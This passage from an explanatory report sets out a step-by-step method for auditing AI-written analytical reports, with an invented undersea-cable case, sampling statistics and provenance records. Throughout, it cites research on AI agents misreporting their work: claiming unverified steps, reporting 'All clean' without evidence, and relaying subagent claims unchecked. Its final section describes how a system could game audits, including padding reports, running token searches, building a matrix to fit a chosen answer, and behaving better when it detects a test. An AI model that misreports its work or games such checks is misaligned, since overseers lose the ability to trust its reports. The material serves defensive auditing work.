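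*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants saw AI answers from Google or the same text presented as ordinary search results, on subjects such as inflation and gun control. References increased trust in the AI answers, and invalid or invented references increased it as much as valid ones. This differs from Ding and colleagues' result, possibly because invented references can look relevant to the answer, while random ones often come from unrelated subjects.

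Li and Aral also tested something close to a process claim. They showed some participants Google's explanation of how its AI search works, including a statement that it uses "high quality web results" to reduce errors. On average, the explanation had no effect on trust, but it increased trust among people who had never used generative AI and made people with less education more willing to share the answers. A general product description is a weaker claim than a statement that an agent graded every source in a report, so the experiment doesn't rule out a larger effect for source grades or matrices.

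Neither study tested intelligence analysts or policymakers, who have more practice at questioning sources. But Pfaff (2026) warns in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal, that even analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and may accept them uncritically when short of time. Pfaff recommends marking which parts of a product came from AI, recording the prompts, and keeping audit logs.

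Openness about uncertainty can also reduce readers' trust in a report. When Li and Aral coloured the passages in which the AI had low confidence, trust fell. It fell less when they coloured high-confidence passages too, but it was still lower than with no colouring. Developers who tune their systems to please readers would therefore have a reason to add references and leave out doubts.

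## How to audit a report, step by step

Checking every sentence of a long AI report could take longer than redoing the analysis, so an auditor has to choose what to check and in what order. The procedure below starts with checks that need only the report and its sources, then moves to checks that need access to the system that wrote it. Experiments support some of the steps, but nobody has tested the whole procedure on intelligence reports.

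| Step | What the auditor needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the process claims and the traces each should have left | The report | Proposal, adapted from checklists for AI agents |
| 2. Request the working papers and run log and compare them with the list | Working papers and log | Experiments in which logs exposed false claims of complete work |
| 3. Check every claim that carries the conclusion | The cited sources | Practice in financial auditing |
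| 4. Check a random sample of the other claims | The cited sources | Probability theory |
| 5. Look for evidence the report leaves out | The log and a fresh search | Research shows the problem, but the remedy is a proposal |
| 6. Regrade the sources blind | Two people | Research on agreement between graders |
| 7. Remove or reverse evidence and rerun | The system | Experiments on shorter tasks; applying them to reports is a proposal |
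| 8. Give a verdict on each process claim | The results so far | Proposal |

The auditor gives each process claim one of four verdicts:

- Performed: a record that the model did not write shows that the step took place, and tests show that a different result would have changed the conclusion.
- Recorded but without effect: the working papers contain the step, but the conclusion stays the same when the auditor changes the step's result in a way that should matter.
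- Contradicted: the log, a source or the report itself is incompatible with the claim.
- Not checkable: the available material neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

An auditor who has a log but cannot rerun the system should write "performed, effect unknown".

### An invented report

The report in this example and all its numbers are invented. It examines why an undersea data cable failed one night in March and concludes that a ship "likely" damaged it on purpose. It has 120 claims that each cite one source, 30 sources with Admiralty grades, and one ACH matrix, which gives the chance of seeing each item of evidence under each explanation.

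| Evidence | Deliberate damage | Anchor accident | Seabed slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship crossed the cable minutes before it failed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The same ship turned and crossed it again | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| There was a storm that night | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A survey found a long drag mark on the seabed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

If the three explanations start out equally likely, the matrix implies a 75 per cent probability of deliberate damage and a 25 per cent probability of an accident, so "likely" is the right word for deliberate damage on Directive 203's scale.

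The report also makes five process claims: that the system verified every citation, weighted each source by its grade, compared the explanations in a matrix before reaching a conclusion, searched for evidence against its leading explanation, and checked its reasoning for confirmation bias.

### Comparing the process claims with the log

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends deciding on the purpose of the analysis first. For an audit, this means writing down, before opening the log, what traces each claimed step should have left there. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents, includes a useful question: if the agent skipped a step, which tool should it have called? An agent that verified every citation must have received every cited page, and one that searched for contrary evidence must have run queries about other explanations.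 A check for confirmation bias might leave no trace, so the auditor can expect difficulty verifying that claim from the log.

The auditor should not treat the report's account of its method as a record of what the system did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared AI coding agents' final messages with their logs in 5,851 real sessions. The messages mentioned only about one action in eleven, which is not a fault in itself because summaries should be short. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its message tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. A method section that closely follows the user's instructions may therefore describe what the system was supposed to do rather than what it did.

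A log entry may also show less than the report claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that the gap is often between a real action and the broader outcome the agent claims for it. In one case, an agent reported "All clean" based on a line that showed only that a check had finished, not that it had found no errors. The auditor should compare the claim with the log entry and check whether the entry shows the outcome or only the action.

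If several agents worked on the report, the auditor needs all their logs. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's warning that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

In the invented case, the log shows that the agents opened 24 of the 30 sources. They saw the other six only as short extracts in search results, and 17 of the 120 claims cite those six, so the claim to have verified every citation is false. The log also contains two searches about storms and anchor accidents, and shows that the system saved the matrix 15 minutes before starting the first draft.

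### Checking the claims that carry the conclusion

The conclusion depends on a claim if the main judgment, or the confidence in it, would change without that claim. The auditor finds these claims by working backwards from the main judgment and by going through the rows of the matrix. The invented report has 12 such claims, and the auditor checks them all.

Random sampling is a poor way to find one decisive error. If the auditor picked 47 of the 120 claims at random, any particular claim would have a 61 per cent chance (73/120) of being left out. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US regulator for company auditors, financial auditors individually examine any item for which they cannot justify the risk of missing an error, and sample only from the rest.

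The cited sources support 11 of the 12 claims. The twelfth is that the ship turned and crossed the cable again, but the cited article describes two ships that each crossed once. The system attributed both crossings to one of them. Removing that claim's row from the matrix changes the result to 67 per cent for an accident and 33 per cent for deliberate damage, which reverses the report's conclusion.

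### How many of the other claims to check

Suppose that 5 per cent of the claims in a very long report are bad. Each random check has a 95 per cent chance of landing on a sound claim, so the chance that $n$ checks find nothing wrong is $0.95^n$. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad claim, the auditor needs

$$0.95^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4,$$

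which means 59 checks. The chance of missing every error is then about 0.049.

A report with 120 claims needs fewer checks, because each sound claim the auditor sets aside raises the share of bad ones among those left. If 6 of the 120 are bad, the chance that 47 checks miss all six is

$$\binom{114}{47} \bigg/ \binom{120}{47} \approx 0.047.$$

With 46 checks, the chance of missing every bad claim is just over 0.05, so 47 is the minimum. In the invented example, the auditor has already checked 12 claims, which leaves 108. If six of those are bad, 42 more checks are enough.

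These numbers hold only if the checker recognises every bad claim. According to PCAOB's standard, an auditor can examine every item and still miss an error, as specialists in the DeepFact experiment often did. If a checker catches only 60 per cent of bad claims in a very long report with a 5 per cent error rate, 3 per cent of checks will detect an error, so the required number of checks rises from 59 to 99. Passing the job to a language model may not help. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared a model's verdicts on 99 claims about agents' work with those of a human coder. The human accepted 36 claims. The model accepted 66, including 37 of the 63 that the human had rejected.

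Of the 42 sampled claims in the invented report, 37 have support, 3 do not, and 2 cite pages that the auditor cannot open. The PCAOB's standard has a sensible rule for missing documents. The auditor treats the affected items as wrong and has to look for other evidence only if that would change the result.

Here, the three unsupported claims suggest that about 8 of the 108 are bad, or 13 if the two unreachable ones also count as bad. Either way, the report has a modest citation problem outside its key claims, so the auditor moves on. An unreachable page cited in a matrix row would justify more work.

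Because the sample is small, finding 3 bad claims in 42 is consistent with 3 to 18 bad claims among the 108, at 95 per cent confidence. Even if all 42 had been sound, up to five of the others could plausibly be bad. The auditor should report these ranges and never write that the citations "passed".

### Looking for evidence the report leaves out

You cannot find what a report omits by checking only its contents. The PCAOB's standard gives the example of unrecorded debts, which auditors cannot find by sampling the recorded ones. They can look through later payments instead, because a payment may be for a debt that nobody recorded.

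A deep research agent can summarise every source correctly and still reach a slanted conclusion if its sources are one-sided. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026), a study of how agents select evidence, points out that the report alone cannot show why the sources are one-sided. The search may not have returned the contrary documents, or the agent may have passed over them or stopped too early. A log can help distinguish these explanations if it includes the full search results.

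The auditor should check the log for pages that the agent found or opened but did not cite, and arrange a fresh search for the best rival explanation, preferably by somebody who has not read the report. In the invented case, the fresh search finds a coastguard notice about two other ships that dragged their anchors in the same storm. The notice never appeared in the agent's search results, so the agent did not suppress it. It makes an accident more believable, but the storm is already in the matrix, so adding the notice as an independent row would count some of the same evidence twice.

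### Testing the grades and the matrix

Two people regrade the 30 sources blind. They agree with each other on 18 sources, and one agrees with the report on 16 and the other on 17, so the report's grades are about as good as another person's. The auditor still has to find out whether the system used those grades.

A good test checks both that a thing exists and that something uses it. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) applied this test to ten software fixes that a team of AI agents had marked as done. Four failed a check of whether the named code existed and whether the program called it where it was supposed to. Ten fixes from one system are too few to estimate a general failure rate. A source grade can fail in the same way if it appears in a scorecard but nothing in the analysis uses it.

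The auditor changes the grade of the article about the two crossings from B2 to E5 and reruns the system from the matrix onwards. The row about the second crossing depends entirely on that article, so with the new grade it should carry little weight and most runs should favour an accident. The system still favours deliberate damage in 15 of 20 runs, compared with 16 of 20 with the original grade. Though the grades were reasonable, they made no detectable difference. Twenty runs could miss a small effect, but they are enough to detect the large one that the new grade should have had.

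To test the matrix, the auditor swaps the 0.6 and the 0.1 in the row about the second crossing, which raises the probability of an accident to 92 per cent, and reruns only the writing step. The system now favours an accident in 17 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 with the original matrix, so the conclusion depends on the matrix. The searches for contrary evidence therefore also affected the conclusion, because they found the storm. Without the storm row, the matrix would have given deliberate damage 86 per cent, and "likely" would have become "very likely".

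Removing a document from the search requires more care, because the agent may search differently the next time for unrelated reasons. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) controls for this by deleting one document from one list of search results, keeping everything the agent did before that point exactly as logged, and replaying the run from there. The paper found that how useful a document looks on its own does not predict how much it affects the agent's later work, so an auditor should also test sources that look less important.

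The auditor should also question the starting odds. If anchor accidents were three times as common as deliberate damage, even the original matrix would have given the two explanations equal odds.

### The verdicts

| Process claim | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| We verified every citation | The agents never opened six of the cited sources | Contradicted |
| We weighted each source by its grade | Changing the key source's grade from B2 to E5 made no detectable difference | Recorded but without effect |
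| We compared the explanations in a matrix before reaching a conclusion | The matrix came before the draft, and reversing a row reversed the conclusion | Performed |
| We searched for evidence against our leading explanation | Two logged searches found the storm, which lowered the probability | Performed |
| We checked our reasoning for confirmation bias | The only trace is the sentence itself | Not checkable |

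A biasing-cue test could show whether the requester's opinion sways the system, but not whether the system carried out the check it describes, so the last verdict would not change.

The verdict on the conclusion needs its own line because it does not follow from the verdicts on the process claims. This system did use a matrix and look for contrary evidence, but it reached the wrong conclusion because it misread one article. Another system might invent its whole method section and still be right about the cable. A summary such as "two of five process claims performed" would leave out the finding that matters most to the reader, which is that the conclusion was wrong.

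### Records to supply in advance

An auditor who asks for a log will often not get one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research. Developers had released code for 83 per cent of them, but only 38 per cent came with execution traces or the random seeds needed to repeat a run. Whoever commissions a report should therefore ask for four things before the work starts.

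The auditor first asks for a link from each claim to a specific passage. If the link only points to a 60-page document, the auditor has to search for the evidence, and two auditors may choose different passages.

Saved copies of the sources matter because pages change and disappear. Each copy should include the whole page, because an excerpt chosen by the model may leave out a sentence that limits the claim.

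The run log should come from software, not from the model. In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) put a wrapper around the language model and the agent's tools to record each prompt, response and tool call, along with the model's name and settings. They demonstrated it on a planned 3D-printing system. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds that a log should include any automatic grader's input, scoring rules and decision. For an AI report, this would cover the agent that approved the draft.

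Finally, the system should save its hypotheses before it collects evidence. No experiment shows that this improves AI reports. The nearest support is an essay by practitioners in The Cipher Brief. *After the Intelligence Cycle* recommends that analysts record each judgment as they make it and never revise the record, so that they can't soften it in hindsight. The essay applies this to human judgments because it doesn't consider a model's account of its own reasoning a reliable record. Heuer's method lets analysts add hypotheses later, and banning additions would do harm, so the system should date each addition and give the reason for it.

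### The W3C provenance model

*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) sets out a standard format for such records, the provenance model of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. The model describes how something came about in terms of entities (such as a document), activities (such as writing) and agents, which bear some responsibility for the activities. An activity uses some entities and generates others. In the cable case, the writing step used the saved matrix and generated the conclusion, and the language model was the responsible agent.

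The model also separates use from derivation, which requires that the earlier entity influenced the later one. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes paint while making a picture but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. The source grades in the invented report are like that paint. The standard does not specify how to establish derivation, so an auditor still needs a test for it.

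In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted this model to AI agents. They added the relations "support" and "contradict", which have no counterpart in the W3C standard, and asked how anyone could know that each relation holds.

| Relation | Example | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Used | The writing step received the matrix | Software records it |
| Generated | The writing step produced the conclusion | Software records it |
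| Depended on | The conclusion would have been different with another matrix | Reruns or similar tests |
| Supports | The article states what the claim states | A person or a model compares the two |

The weakest records are those an agent makes about itself, including its citations. Wang and colleagues also found little sign that existing systems protect their logs against later changes. One common protection is to store with each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry then makes every later fingerprint wrong. But whoever holds the log could recalculate all the fingerprints to hide a change, so a second organisation should keep a copy of the latest one.

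Software can also link an agent's claims to the actions and files behind them, as the prototype in *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) does. Its bottom layer copies the session record, but a language model groups the entries and draws the links. An auditor can use the links to find evidence faster but should open the underlying entry before relying on one. The evaluation so far consists of two case studies.

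### The proposal for claim-level auditability

In February 2026, Rasheed and colleagues proposed a standard for the links between claims and evidence. Each source record would contain an identifier, an address, an excerpt and a time stamp. Further records would describe the reasoning steps, and labelled links would show whether one item supports or contradicts another. They define four measures, which the invented report can illustrate:

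- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source. Counting only sources that the agents opened, it is 103 of 120, or 86 per cent.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim. The random sample puts it between 88 and 93 per cent, depending on the two unreachable pages.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses. If the auditor finds four conflicts and the report mentions one, it is 25 per cent.
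- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

The proposal would make steps 3 and 4 much faster. It is less useful for finding missing evidence, because it counts only conflicts between sources the agent retrieved. A one-sided search could find no conflicts to disclose.

Rasheed and colleagues also want reviewers to be able to verify claims without rerunning the system. They object that a rerun may differ because the model makes new choices, which is a good reason to repeat each version many times. Reruns are still needed because the reasoning steps in their records would be the model's own account. Those records could show what supports a claim, but only a test can show what influenced the conclusion.

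### What an audit costs

Rasheed and colleagues define audit effort in minutes per claim but report no measured times. The hours below are assumptions for the invented report.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| List the process claims and study the log | | 4 |
| Check the key claims | 12 at 15 minutes | 3 |
| Check the random sample | 42 at 6 minutes | 4.2 |
| Look for missing evidence | | 2 |
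| Regrade the sources | 30 at 5 minutes, two people | 5 |
| Set up and read the reruns | 80 partial runs | 3 |
| Write up the results | | 2 |

The total is about 23 hours, and the 54 content claims take an average of 8 minutes each. The reruns don't repeat any searches, so computing should cost far less than people's time.

An auditor with less time should check the key claims first. In this example, checking them took three hours and overturned the conclusion, while regrading took five hours and changed nothing. An auditor who can rerun the system should also test whether the grades have any effect before paying two people to judge their quality.

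### A version for one hour and no log

Most readers have neither 23 hours nor a log. They can still do the following:

1. Mark the main judgment and the process claims (5 minutes).
2. Pick the five claims that support the judgment most directly and read the cited passages (25 minutes).
3. Check five other claims at random (10 minutes).
4. Search for the most obvious rival explanation and see whether the report deals with it (10 minutes).
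5. Remove the strongest row from the matrix and see which explanation wins, then compare the source grades with the stated confidence (10 minutes).

Checking five random claims is enough only to expose a bad report. If 30 per cent of the claims are unsupported, as in the output of many systems tested in 2026, the reader has an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one. If 5 per cent are unsupported, the chance is 23 per cent.

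Without a log or reruns, the reader can give a process claim only two of the four verdicts, "contradicted" and "not checkable". If an hour of checking finds no problems, the reader has reason to rely somewhat more on the report's content, but this does not show that anyone carried out the method.

### How a system could pass without doing the analysis

A developer who knows the checklist can build a system to satisfy it, and training could produce the same result unintentionally. Smyth and colleagues suggest that models may learn to make their work look finished because graders cannot tell finished work from a convincing summary. Similarly, an audit that rewards signs of analysis could teach models to produce those signs without doing the analysis.

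The easiest way to game the random checks is to pad the report with trivial, correct claims. If six of a report's 120 claims are bad and the system adds 120 trivial ones, the bad share falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and the chance that 47 random checks find at least one bad claim falls from 95 to 73 per cent. Padding does not weaken a full check of the key claims, which is another reason to choose those first.

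A system could also open every cited page but ignore the text, and counting pages in the log would not reveal this. Removing sources and rerunning the analysis would expose it. The system could run a few searches for contrary evidence with queries unlikely to find any, which an independent search might expose. It could also vary the source grades at random to avoid a suspicious row of B2s, but blind regrading should catch that.

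A matrix built to fit the answer is harder to detect. The system could choose its conclusion without stating it, fill in a matrix that favours it, save the matrix and then write the report from it. The time stamps would be in the right order, and the report would change when the auditor reversed a row, because the writing step reads the matrix. Saving the hypotheses in advance would not help much either, since a system can list three explanations and already favour one. To detect this, the auditor has to give the same evidence to people or to a different model and compare their matrices with the system's.

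Finally, a system may behave better when it detects an audit. Smyth and colleagues tried to reduce this risk with neutral prompts that did not look like tests. An auditor can do the same by submitting test requests through the ordinary channel, in the requester's usual style, and by altering different sources and rows in each audit.
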